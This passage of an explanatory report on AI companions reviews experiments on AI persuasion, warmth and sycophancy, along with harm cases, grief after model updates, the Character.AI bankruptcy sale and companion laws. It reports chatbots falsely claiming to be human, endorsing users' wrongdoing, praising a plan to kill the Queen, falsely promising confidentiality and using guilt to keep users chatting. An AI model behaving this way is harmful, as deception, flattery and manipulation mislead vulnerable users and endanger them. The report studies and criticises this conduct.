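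True claims had an advantage mainly among people who were already confident. In the pooled results, the AI was about 17 points more persuasive when arguing for the truth if people were initially 90% confident, but only about one point more persuasive if they were 50% confident. Confidence is an imperfect defence against false claims, because 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

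The experiments probably overstate how easily people fall for false claims in daily life. Participants gained nothing by being right, and few probably cared whether a billiard ball is rougher than a scaled-down Earth would be. The team measured their answers immediately after each conversation, so some may have changed their minds again by the next day. The AI also argued for a fixed answer as persuasively as it could, whereas a companion that makes an unintentional mistake may drop the claim when the user objects.

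### Whether warmth makes an AI more persuasive

Companions differ from these advisers in their warmth and in how much they know about the user. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, tested both features. They asked 407 British adults to consider an invented city building a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for risks, which would leave less for other services. Participants decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. After talking to an AI assistant that argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, they answered both questions again.

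The assistant used the same arguments with everyone, but the team randomly varied its style. The warm version added greetings, praise and emojis. The personalised version explained its points with analogies from the participant's work or hobbies, so a gardener might have read about drainage in flower beds.

The plain assistant, neither warm nor personalised, reduced confidence in the experts the most. Adding only warmth or only personalisation weakened this effect by about seven points. The assistant with both was 3.6 points less persuasive than the plain one, a difference that could be due to chance.

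A companion is usually both warm and personal, so the effect of adding warmth to an assistant that already knows the user may be more relevant. The team's estimates imply that this made the assistant slightly more persuasive:

−7.16 + 11.25 = 4.09 points

The first number is the effect of warmth alone, and the second is the adjustment when the assistant is also personalised. With about 100 people in each group, a four-point difference could easily be due to chance. The seven-point losses are also uncertain, because the study was too small to detect effects of that size reliably. The results are better evidence that warmth was unnecessary for persuasion than that it hinders persuasion.

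### Trust as a link between warmth and persuasion

Yazan and colleagues also tested whether warmth persuades people by making them trust the AI. They estimated this indirect effect much as Yao and colleagues did in their self-esteem survey, by multiplying the strength of the link between warmth and trust by that of the link between trust and persuasion. They measured trust in the assistant's ability (competent trust) separately from emotional trust, which is closer to feeling comfortable relying on it. People with more competent trust moved further away from the experts. But warmth did not measurably raise either kind of trust, so the indirect effect was close to zero (−0.007 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.026 to 0.008).

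Among people with the same level of competent trust, those with more emotional trust were persuaded less. If that also holds for companions, someone could feel entirely at ease with a companion and still not follow its advice about a mortgage. But the researchers measured trust after people had made their decisions, so the decisions may have influenced the ratings.

The warmth in this experiment was also superficial. Participants already rated the neutral assistant 4.49 out of 7 for warmth, and a few emojis from an unfamiliar assistant are unlikely to create the feelings that people have for a companion after months of conversation. The study is therefore evidence against the idea that a friendly tone is enough to win trust, but it provides little evidence about attachment.

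After talking to the assistant, between 54% and 60% of participants who had approved the experts' budget rejected it, while only 9.5% of those who had rejected it then approved it. Neither the assistant's warmth nor personalisation made a detectable difference. The experts could not reply, and no group reconsidered the budget without talking to the AI. Some participants may also have switched because the city was imaginary and they had nothing at stake.

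### What political experiments add

Political experiments have tested personalisation on opinions that people actually hold. Yazan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, with 77,000 participants, in which tailoring arguments to the individual was ineffective. Arguments were more persuasive when they contained more information. That fits the flood experiment, in which the personalised version added analogies to the same arguments but no further information about the budget.

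Other findings are more favourable to personalisation. In one study, GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than human debaters. Hause Lin and his colleagues first found that personalisation was the most effective strategy in the political conversations they studied. But when they added a comparison group that received no personalised replies, they found no significant difference. If every conversation in a study is personalised, researchers can easily credit personalisation for the effect of arguments that would have persuaded anyone.

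A companion's knowledge of a user's life may therefore add less to its persuasiveness than people fear, at least on public questions. This is only partly reassuring, because a language model can supply any amount of information, true or false. Hackenburg's and Lin's teams both found that inaccurate claims could persuade as well as accurate ones. According to Jones and colleagues, studies of this kind typically shift opinions by about 5 to 15 points out of 100, much less than their own experiments with science questions did.

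Political topics may also be poorly suited to testing the effects of personal knowledge. A companion's knowledge of a user's marriage has little bearing on tax policy, but it could matter a great deal when she asks whether to leave her husband.

### Agreement and the willingness to apologise

People who ask a companion about their relationships often want to know whether they are in the right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law.

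Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint drew part of its evidence from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and others vote on who was at fault. The team selected 2,000 posts in which the voters had blamed the writer, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. This comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because they could disagree with the voters only by being more lenient. Strangers on Reddit can also be harsh. Still, a model that sides with the user in about half of such cases is a poor guide to when to apologise.

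The published paper reports three experiments with 2,405 people, and the preprint describes two of these designs in detail. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a quarrel and read either a reply that took their side or one that did not. In the other, 800 people talked with an AI for eight rounds about a real quarrel from their past. The team set up the AI either to endorse participants' actions about as often as commercial models do or not to endorse them. Participants answered the questions below on scales from 1 to 7.

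| Effect of a sycophantic AI, compared with one that was not | Imagined quarrel | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

The effect on people's own quarrels was smaller but matters more, because they knew the other person and had their own memories of the quarrel. Their willingness to apologise changed by half a point, which is modest. Someone who asks an AI about every argument for a year might have many such changes, but a single conversation cannot show whether they add up.

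Sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may be why people became less willing to make amends. For example, if a man forgets his wife's birthday and the reply discusses only how tired he has been, nothing in it prompts him to think about how she felt.

The comparison does not show how much of the difference was harm. Both groups talked to an AI, and the AI that did not take participants' side may have made them more willing to apologise than they would have been without any AI. No one judged who was at fault in the participants' own quarrels, so some of those who became surer that they were right may have been correct.

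The experiments also measured intentions rather than behaviour. People who say they would apologise often don't, and someone who is still angry after a chat may ring the other person the next morning to make up. To show that behaviour changed, the researchers would have had to contact participants later, and ideally also the people they had quarrelled with.

### What made people trust the AI

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants trusted the sycophantic AI more than the non-sycophantic one, rated its replies about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. Praise and emojis did not raise trust in the flood experiment, but the assistants there never endorsed anything the participant had done or believed. This suggests that trust depends more on whether the AI takes the user's side than on whether it sounds kind.

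The Decoder reports that neither a neutral, machine-like tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI weakened the effects of sycophancy. A developer could therefore remove emojis and terms of endearment from a companion and still leave users with too high an opinion of their own conduct.

These links might also reinforce one another. If people return to an AI because it agrees with them, and developers train it on the replies that users prefer, it will agree with them more. The experiments suggest that agreement makes people intend to return, but the team did not check whether participants came back.

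### A week of messages with a stranger

The experiment that came closest to testing the whole chain was about romance-baiting scams, in which criminals spend weeks building a friendship or romance by text message, then persuade the victim to put money into a fake investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI could win trust as well as a person does, and whether people who trusted it would do as it asked.

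The researchers recruited volunteers, mainly from a university community, for what they described as a study of how people form relationships online. For seven days, each volunteer exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a trained member of the university's staff and the other was an AI, but the volunteers believed both were human. The conversations were friendly and never romantic. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The ethics board had approved the deception, and the researchers told the volunteers the truth afterwards.

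Of the 32 people who began the main study, 22 finished. They trusted the AI more than the human partner overall (p = 0.007), and the difference was clearest for emotional trust. About 46% installed an app on the AI's recommendation, compared with 18% on the human partner's. One volunteer called the AI's company "almost addictive". Another wrote "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real" after learning the truth.

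About ten volunteers complied with the AI and four with the human. With so few people, the reliability of this difference depends on how many complied with both. If all four who complied with the human also complied with the AI, then six people complied only with the AI and nobody complied only with the human. A standard test for paired answers would then give a p-value of about 0.03. If even one volunteer complied only with the human, seven would have complied only with the AI, and the p-value would be about 0.07.

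The requests were not identical either. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, and each gave a different reason. Some volunteers may have had more use for the productivity app. The human partners were also at a disadvantage, since they were chatting as part of their regular jobs after six hours of training. Real scammers have months of practice, and many work under threat of violence. Volunteers also had much more contact with the AI, sending it roughly 70% to 80% of their messages.

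### How far the scam experiment applies to companions

Gressel and colleagues compared two partners and found that the more trusted one also obtained more compliance. They did not show that the volunteers who trusted the AI most were the ones who installed its app. The AI might have been more successful because it argued better, as GPT-5 did against human advisers who were strangers to the participants.

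A Replika user also knows that it is a program, whereas these volunteers thought they were making a human friend. Some did have doubts. One asked whether the partner was using AI to write the messages, but accepted a denial. After the team revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one. The researchers attribute this to hindsight, but it might also mean that some people had suspected it all along and trusted the AI anyway.

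Installing a free app is also a small favour that many people would do for an acquaintance, so it doesn't show how many of the volunteers would have handed over their savings. The way criminals organise their work is better evidence that trust can lead to serious losses. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, who explained that junior workers build the relationship and, once the victim trusts them, must pass the victim to senior staff, who take the money. Criminal businesses would be unlikely to pay for weeks of conversation if strangers gave up their savings just as easily. However, their victims, like the volunteers, believe that they have met a person.

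### The link that remains untested

None of these experiments measured people's attachment to an AI and then exposed them to a false claim from it. The idea that attachment makes people believe falsehoods is therefore an inference from studies of other things. Jones and colleagues mention that emotional attachment might make people easier to influence, but did not measure it.

The inference is plausible, but attachment could also have the opposite effect. Long-term users have seen their companion forget names and contradict itself, so they may have learned to love it without relying on it for facts.

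A direct test could use people who already have companions. Researchers would measure each user's attachment and then present a harmless false claim, such as an invented fact about an animal. At random, the claim would come either from the user's own companion or from an unfamiliar chatbot. The unfamiliar chatbot is necessary because people who become attached to an AI may be more trusting in general. Suppose that attached users believed 60% of the claims from their own companion and 45% of those from the unfamiliar one, while unattached users believed 50% and 45%. The extra belief that went with attachment would be:

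(60 − 45) − (50 − 45) = 10 percentage points

Even this would not prove that attachment was the cause, because attached users might also have received better advice from their companions in the past. To test whether belief changes behaviour, researchers could, for example, ask participants to bet part of their payment on whether the claim is true.

If attachment makes false claims more dangerous, it may do so mainly by leading people to keep believing an AI after they have good reason to stop. Jones and colleagues found that strangers already believed an AI when they were unsure of the answer, so attachment could add little there. But only 21% still followed it when they were confident and had seen it proved wrong four times. An attached user might be more forgiving. In the scam experiment, the AI forgot one volunteer's name and reintroduced itself to people it had already met, and the volunteers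 readily accepted its excuses.

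## Cases of harm, deception and loss

Researchers cannot ethically test whether a companion's false claims will lead somebody into danger, so most evidence of serious harm comes from individual cases. These show that such harm can happen, but not how often. A person's messages with the companion may suggest how the harm came about, but they seldom establish what caused it, because many of the people involved were already ill or unhappy.

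The lack of a rate matters because some users of any popular product will die by suicide whether or not it harms them. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) counts more than 2.1 million American Character.AI accounts registered to minors. Suppose, for illustration, that each belongs to a different teenager and that 5 in every 100,000 teenagers die by suicide each year:

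2,100,000 × 5 ÷ 100,000 = 105 deaths a year

That is how many deaths to expect if the app had no effect. A few known cases therefore cannot show whether the app raises or lowers the risk.

News coverage often overlooks the difference between association and causation. The full headline of Harrison Dupré's *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions* (2026) states that chatbots "appear to be causing" serious psychological harms. The paper she reported on, by researchers in London, drew on existing studies and linked emotional relationships with chatbots to outcomes such as addiction-like attachment and self-harm.

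### The man who went to meet "Big sis Billie"

In August 2025, the Reuters journalist Jeff Horwitz reported on the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old from New Jersey. A stroke had left him cognitively impaired, and he had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. That March, he chatted on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot character. The transcript, which his family gave to Reuters, is only about a thousand words long. The chatbot flirted with him, repeatedly told him it was real, and gave him a New York address and a door code. He hurried out in the dark to catch a train, fell near a car park and died after three days on life support.

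His daughter argued that he would probably not have believed a woman was waiting for him if the chatbot had not claimed to be real. Meta declined to comment on the death or explain why its chatbots could make such claims. It said only that Billie was not the celebrity Kendall Jenner, whose likeness an earlier version had used. Reuters also obtained Meta's internal chatbot rules, which did not forbid chatbots from claiming to be real or suggesting meetings in person.

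The daughter's argument is persuasive, since he would have had no reason to make the journey without the invitation and address, though the fall was an accident that could have happened on any hurried trip.

The case is weaker evidence about attachment because the exchange was short and his impairment may explain why he believed the chatbot. He also seems to have thought he was writing to a person, as the volunteers in the romance-scam experiment did, although his chat carried a notice that AI had generated the messages.

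### Jaswant Singh Chail and his Replika

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, who was 19, in the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. He told them he was there to kill the Queen. He later pleaded guilty to an offence under the Treason Act, and in October 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years in custody, to begin in a psychiatric hospital.

The court heard that Chail had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with "Sarai", a Replika companion he had created about three weeks before his arrest. When he told Sarai he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. When he wrote that his purpose was to kill the Queen, it called this "very wise". He had come to believe that Sarai was an angel and that they would be together after death.

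It is unclear how much Sarai's messages influenced Chail. He had previously applied to join the Ministry of Defence Police and the Grenadier Guards to get close to the royal family, and the judge found that he had homicidal thoughts before he became psychotic, so he evidently did not get the idea from Sarai. The messages may have strengthened his resolve, much as sycophantic replies made participants in experiments surer that they were right, or he might have gone to Windsor anyway.

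Replika's maker, Luka, was not on trial, so the court did not decide whether the company was at all responsible. The BBC quoted the app's terms, which described Replika as software for improving users' mood and said that Luka was not a healthcare provider.

### The death of Sewell Setzer

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to characters on Character.AI, especially one modelled on a queen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October.

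In his surviving chats, he role-played a romance with the character and told it about suicidal thoughts. In one exchange published by *The New York Times*, the character told him not to hurt himself but added that it would die if it lost him. In their last exchange, he wrote about coming home to the character, and it urged him to do so. His mother's lawyers presented its reply as encouragement to die. The same words could also fit a love story in which somebody returns from a journey, which is one reason a model playing a role can miss a real emergency.

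According to the Goethe-Institut's *Artificial empathy*, the lawsuit also accused the company of programming its system to imitate a real person, a licensed psychotherapist and an adult lover, and alleged that this made the boy no longer want to live in the real world.

Character.AI expressed sorrow and denied the claims. It told reporters that the user had rewritten the most sexually explicit messages himself, using a feature for editing a character's replies. In court, it argued that the US Constitution protected its chatbots' output as speech.

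In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue. At that stage a judge must assume the allegations are true, so her ruling did not establish that they were. Character.AI settled several lawsuits in 2026, including Garcia's, as Harrison Dupré notes in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026). The terms are not public, and because of the settlement no jury will decide what caused the boy's death. A therapist had also diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder. His chatbot use could have been a symptom of these problems, could have made them worse, or both.

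Another court may still examine how the company designed and marketed its product. The Kentucky Attorney General filed a complaint on 8 January 2026, alleging that the company marketed a dangerous product as harmless entertainment.

### Grief after an update

Companies sometimes change a companion's behavior for all users at once. Researchers can treat such a change as a natural experiment, an outside event that affects people regardless of how they were feeling. If users become upset on the day of an update, their earlier loneliness cannot explain the timing.

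De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, studied how users reacted in February 2023, when Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika and companions began to answer advances with "let's change the subject". They used software to classify the emotions in 12,793 posts by 3,784 people on Replika forums on Reddit from that January and February. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the update to 141 a day after it, and positive posts from 24 to 60. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 in total (0.13% of posts) before the update to 63 (0.65%) after it.

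The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points after the update but fell by one point over the same weeks of the previous year, so the season does not explain the rise. The share also fell after another Replika update, in June 2023.

It is harder to say how much of this was grief. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that the software had classed as sad. Of these, 65 did express sadness, and 40 linked it to losing the companion. Posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321, so a lot of people were also angry about losing a feature they had paid for.

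The study also compares posts rather than following the same people over time. Posts per day quadrupled, so many of the people complaining in February may have written nothing in January. The 3,784 people who posted were about 0.15% of Replika's 2.5 million active users, and the rest may have been heartbroken, mildly annoyed or unaware of the update.

De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things for ever and rate how disappointed they would be and how much they would mourn. Users expected to be about as disappointed to lose Replika as their favourite app (75 out of 100 for each), but to mourn Replika more. They expected to mourn only a pet more than Replika (75, against 64). This suggests these users saw Replika as more than a good product, though the team had recruited them from Replika's official online communities, where the most devoted users are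 likely to be.

### Why a change hurts

Forum posts cannot show which part of an update upset people, so De Freitas and colleagues also ran an experiment with 320 users of companion apps. Participants imagined that their app had just been updated and were randomly assigned to read either that their companion was unchanged or that it had turned cold and rejected them. Some in each group also read that the company would let them restore the earlier version. The table shows how much they expected to mourn, on a scale from 0 to 100.

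| After the update | No way to restore the old version | Option to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8 | 16 |
| Companion cold | 51 | 39 |

The option to go back reduced mourning for a cold companion by about 12 points, but most of the mourning remained. The option slightly increased mourning for a companion that had not changed, perhaps because the offer made people suspect a change.

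Users can feel a sense of loss even when their companion improves. In another experiment, 302 users gave an average mourning score of 14 if nothing had changed and 21 if their companion had become better at understanding language. The score was 40 if the companion's new abilities allowed it to be in love with 600 other users at the same time. Users' reactions seem to depend on whether the companion still feels like the same partner, which engineers may not consider when they test an upgrade.

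These experiments are better evidence of cause than the forum posts, but they involved only imagined losses, and people often overestimate how long a loss will upset them.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, the warmer model that many ChatGPT users had confided in. In *People fall in love with all kinds of things including AI chatbots*, Ingram describes users who found the new model cold or compared the change to losing a friend. OpenAI at first refused to let them return to GPT-4o, but relented after a petition and angry posts.

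De Freitas and his colleagues later compared this episode with the Replika update, using 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each. Boles reports that the share of negative posts rose from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forums and from 13% to 38% on the Replika forums. About 15% of the ChatGPT posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, and 20% of the Replika posts that did, also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

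The Replika figures do not quite match those in the team's earlier paper, where the daily counts imply a rise from about 25% to 38%. The team may have selected or classified the posts differently the second time. Both analyses show a clear rise, but its size is uncertain.

The ChatGPT reaction may have been milder because OpenAI had announced GPT-5 in advance, or because fewer people on those forums had a romantic relationship with the chatbot. Some of the negative posts were probably ordinary complaints about a new product. De Freitas told Boles that the software detects only the words people use, which is not the same as a clinical assessment.

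Users' next actions are better evidence of attachment. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) draws on 13 interviews, 43 survey responses and more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments. Some users wrote instructions to make an updated model behave like their old companion, or moved the companion to another company's AI. Those who moved did so to keep what they had, rather than to get something better as most customers do when they switch suppliers, which fits attachment theory's account of separation distress.

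Devoted users regularly discuss such losses. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) used software to group posts from a Reddit community for people with AI partners, and one of the six main themes was coping with updates and loss.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that could be several hundred thousand people, though many may simply have liked its writing. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026) argues that such endings leave users without closure.

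### Teenagers' accounts

Most people in these studies of updates were adults. For *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), researchers searched Reddit for posts by teenagers. They started with 895,600 posts from 260 forums and used keywords to find ones that might concern overreliance on a chatbot. A language model then selected posts that seemed to be by people aged 13 to 17 and copied out relevant passages. This left 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts, which the researchers sorted into 53 topics.

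The posts describe companions as a source of comfort, a way to explore identity and a place to practise relationships. They also describe attachment that interfered with friendships and schoolwork. Some users complained that characters drifted into romantic or sexual role-play they did not want. Others felt guilt, obligation or grief even though they knew the companion was artificial. Updates and outages also upset young users, much as they upset adults.

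These accounts cannot show how common such problems are. The keyword search ranked posts higher if they combined attachment with distress, and the instructions for choosing quotations prioritized dependence and difficulty stopping. A teenager who enjoyed chatting for a month and then moved on to another hobby would probably not appear in the data.

It is also uncertain how many of the writers were teenagers. The language model could not check anyone's age, so it relied on clues such as mentions of parents, teachers and exams. In a test on 1,000 posts, it found 74.0% of those labelled as written by teenagers and wrongly accepted about 1.6% of the rest. In the actual study, it accepted 6,511 of 9,884 posts, or 65.9%. If it was equally accurate there, the true share of posts by teenagers (t) would follow from:

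0.740t + 0.016(1 − t) = 0.659

t ≈ 0.89

Adults use the same forums, so teenagers are unlikely to have written nearly nine in ten of these posts. The model may therefore have accepted more posts by adults than the test suggests.

In 2025, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, as Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. A stronger study could compare 17-year-olds who lost their companions with 18-year-olds who kept them. The two groups should otherwise be much alike, provided they had given their real ages.

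### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI's remaining users now face the sale of the platform. The company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and said it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

On 2 December, Character.ai announced the result of its bankruptcy auction. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the app, the brand and the AI models, with a bid worth more than $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of this is cash. Disney won a $20 million licence to some of the company's technology, but the licence does not include the app or users' chats. Judge Brendan Shannon must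 approve both sales and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, found that the winning bidder was formed on 13 November, the day before Character.AI chose its $10 million offer to open the auction. Character.AI asked to keep the name of the bidder's backer confidential, but the judge insisted on disclosure. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

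State attorneys general had objected from the start to the handling of users' data. In October, those of 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for anyone who acquired the platform and its data. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of these conditions in the standard contract that the company filed on 5 November.

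A coalition of 42 attorneys general then filed an objection on 23 November. The Illinois Attorney General, who joined it, said the data for sale covered more than 21 million American accounts and included chats, IP addresses and the risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it flagged. The proposed terms allowed the buyer to ignore the existing privacy policy, refuse requests to delete data and resell it. The coalition asked the court to reject those terms, exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from any sale, and impose conditions to protect users.

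Character.AI replied that it was not selling information to a data buyer. It said users' information would move with the platform so that they could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but the buyer would not receive under-18 users' accounts or associated data. It also said the buyer was committed to maintaining its safety and privacy standards.

Excluding under-18 accounts partly meets the states' demands, but the states also want to protect chats that users created as minors, and some of those may be in adult accounts. Someone who confided in a character at 15 in 2023 could now have an adult account, and so could a 15-year-old who gave a false age.

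### What the sale means for attached users

A sale gives the buyer control over the companion as well as the data. The buyer could change or delete the model, the written instructions and the stored conversations behind each character. Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, argues that such bonds differ from personal relationships because a third party controls one of the two partners. A user could keep her account after the sale and still find that her companion behaved like a different character.

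The chats are unusually sensitive because people wrote them to something they treated as a confidant. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, describes a test by two consumer groups in which a "therapist" character promised, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me". This was untrue even before the bankruptcy, since the company stored the conversations. A user who believed it may have confided things she would otherwise have kept to herself. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reports that the sale would transfer users' chats without asking them again.

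Someone who wanted to manipulate these users could learn from those chats what each of them fears. Nobody has shown that the buyer plans to do this. But guilt-laden messages can make even people who have just met a chatbot stay longer, and these users may have confided in theirs for years.

A user can protect herself by deleting her account before the sale, but this is harder if she is attached to her companion. She would lose the companion's record of everything they have talked about, whereas someone who closes a shopping account loses only a list of old orders. She may also feel that she is ending the relationship herself.

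Blocking the sale could hurt attached users too. If no other buyer took over, the app might close and all its companions disappear, although a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, makes this less likely. Namvarpour and colleagues recommend letting users take their data with them when they leave a companion app. If Character.AI's users could download their chats and characters before the sale, they could refuse to share their secrets with the new owner without losing the whole history of the relationship.

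## Safeguards and laws, and how well they work

A safeguard works only if it interrupts the step that causes the harm. A label that says a companion is software might weaken a user's sense that someone is there, but it does nothing about messages that make the user feel guilty for leaving. American lawmakers have mostly required labels and referrals to crisis services. There is better evidence for measures that few laws require, such as warning people that an AI may try to persuade them.

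### A warning before the conversation

A warning is meant to help people after they hear a claim but before they believe it. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, published in September 2026, Orchinik and Rand tested a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Randomly chosen participants first read a few sentences explaining that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. The others read no warning. Everyone then had at least three exchanges with an AI that tried to change their mind about a political issue, usually by arguing against their existing view.

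In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. They answered four questions about housing policy and chose which of two charities should receive $100. The warning reduced the AI's influence by 1.81 points on a 100-point scale. In the second experiment, 1,216 people talked to Grok 4.5 about one of 15 issues, such as the minimum wage. The same warning reduced its influence by 3.23 points, a result just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053).

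Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the AI had been instructed to argue, but this made no detectable difference. The reduction was 3.50 points with this information and 3.23 without it (p = 0.86), so a general reason for suspicion seems to have been enough.

Across both experiments, warnings cut the change in people's attitudes by 48.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from 36.8% to 59.5%. The halving is impressive for a few sentences of text, but there was not much to halve. Without a warning, people moved by an average of 8.42 points. When Orchinik and Rand averaged the effect in points instead of percentages, the warning prevented only 2.06 points of movement. (This is less than half of 8.42, presumably because the two calculations give the topics different weights.)

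A warning could do harm if it made people distrust accurate answers from AI. Participants' general trust in generative AI fell by only 0.83 points out of 100, which could easily be chance, and the confidence interval rules out a fall of more than about 2.4 points. But people can trust AI in general and still doubt a particular accurate answer. Orchinik and Rand did not compare accurate with inaccurate arguments, so the warning may also have made people resist good ones, such as a companion's argument for having a lump examined.

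### Whether a warning would protect attached users

The result does not carry over directly from new users to attached ones. The warning draws on a theory that people resist persuasion once they recognise the attempt. People can easily suspect the motives of a chatbot they have just started using. Someone who has confided in the same companion for a year may decide that the warning is about other chatbots, and by then may have clicked past it several hundred times.

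The experiments also concerned arguments about politics, whereas "I'll be lonely without you" offers no argument to discount.

Information from outside a conversation can weaken trust in an AI. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who were confident of an answer became much warier of a bad AI adviser after somebody showed them its mistakes. Researchers could test whether this works on attached users by having the users' own companions make harmless false claims and warning half of the users.

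### Reminders that the companion is not human

Reminders that a companion is an AI are meant to counter anthropomorphism. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, the New York lawmaker Alex Bores said that people know they are talking to an AI but start to treat it as human anyway, and that a reminder "interrupts that process". On this view, a reminder can help even users who already know, because it brings to mind something they have stopped thinking about.

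However, a reminder that a companion is artificial could fully correct a user's beliefs without weakening their attachment. Most participants in the British trial by Kirk and colleagues thought that AI is not conscious, and many still felt sad to lose it. Teenagers on Reddit described grieving for companions they knew were artificial. The research on "sociomorphing" that Freire and colleagues describe also suggests that people respond socially to machines without seeing them as human.

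Labels do not seem to protect judgement much either. In the sycophancy experiments, telling people that a reply came from an AI did not weaken the reply's effects. Such a label identifies the source but, unlike Orchinik and Rand's warning, gives no reason to doubt the reply.

Reminders that a companion is an AI could help people who believe it is human, but the companion's own messages can contradict them. Thongbue Wongbandue's chat with "Big sis Billie" carried an AI notice, but the character insisted that it was real. Preventing the character from making that claim would have been more useful than the notice.

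A reminder may also hurt. Suppose a widower with no close friends opens the app after a bad day and reads that nobody is there. He already knew that, so the message only reminds him that he is alone. New York State Assembly's *A. 6767* (2025), a bill separate from the law that New York enacted, would have required a notice that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion". That wording would contradict a companion that claimed to suffer when the user left, but it is also the most likely to upset him. How often reminders cause distress, and whether it outweighs any benefit, is still debated more than measured.

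### Changing the product

Companies could instead reduce relationship-seeking behaviour so that users form weaker bonds. The British trial suggests that this would work, but not that it would make the average user happier. Because attachment peaked at moderate warmth, making a very warm companion slightly more restrained might strengthen users' attachment to it.

A cooler tone would not stop flattery either. To protect a user's judgement about a quarrel with her husband, for example, the developer has to change what the companion agrees with.

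Neutral farewells are a much simpler safeguard. People stayed longer after a manipulative reply to their goodbye than after a kind one, and the app Flourish doesn't use manipulative replies. A neutral farewell won't make anyone less attached, but it removes one way of exploiting attachment, with no obvious loss to users.

Session breaks are meant to limit excessive use. A prompt after three hours of continuous use would reach a teenager who chats from dinner until midnight, but not one who opens the app ten times a day for twenty minutes each time, although both spend more than three hours on it. Time spent is also an imperfect guide to dependence, as the survey of older people in Guangzhou suggested.

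An age limit can prevent attachment altogether if the company knows how old its users are. Character.AI's restrictions on minors were voluntary, and the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) records the states' concern that a buyer could reverse them. Introducing a limit after teenagers already have companions takes those companions away, which can cause grief.

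When a company changes or withdraws a companion, notice gives users time to save their chats and say goodbye. Character.AI's *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) told users on 12 October that the platform would close if no suitable buyer appeared, and linked to sources of support. Seven weeks later, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* told them that the platform would continue under a new owner. Such a wait may also be distressing. The evidence is better for letting users restore the old version, which somewhat reduced how much people expected to mourn a companion that had turned cold.

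### New York and California

New York's AI companion law, *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), took effect on 5 November 2025. It requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect users' expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and to refer those users to crisis services. Operators must also tell users that they are not communicating with a human. They must do this at the start of a conversation, though once a day is enough, and at least every three hours if the conversation continues. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

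The law covers systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a personal dialogue. It exempts any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. The maker of a general assistant could argue that its product is exempt. If that argument succeeded, the law would not cover the kind of AI that most people use for company or support.

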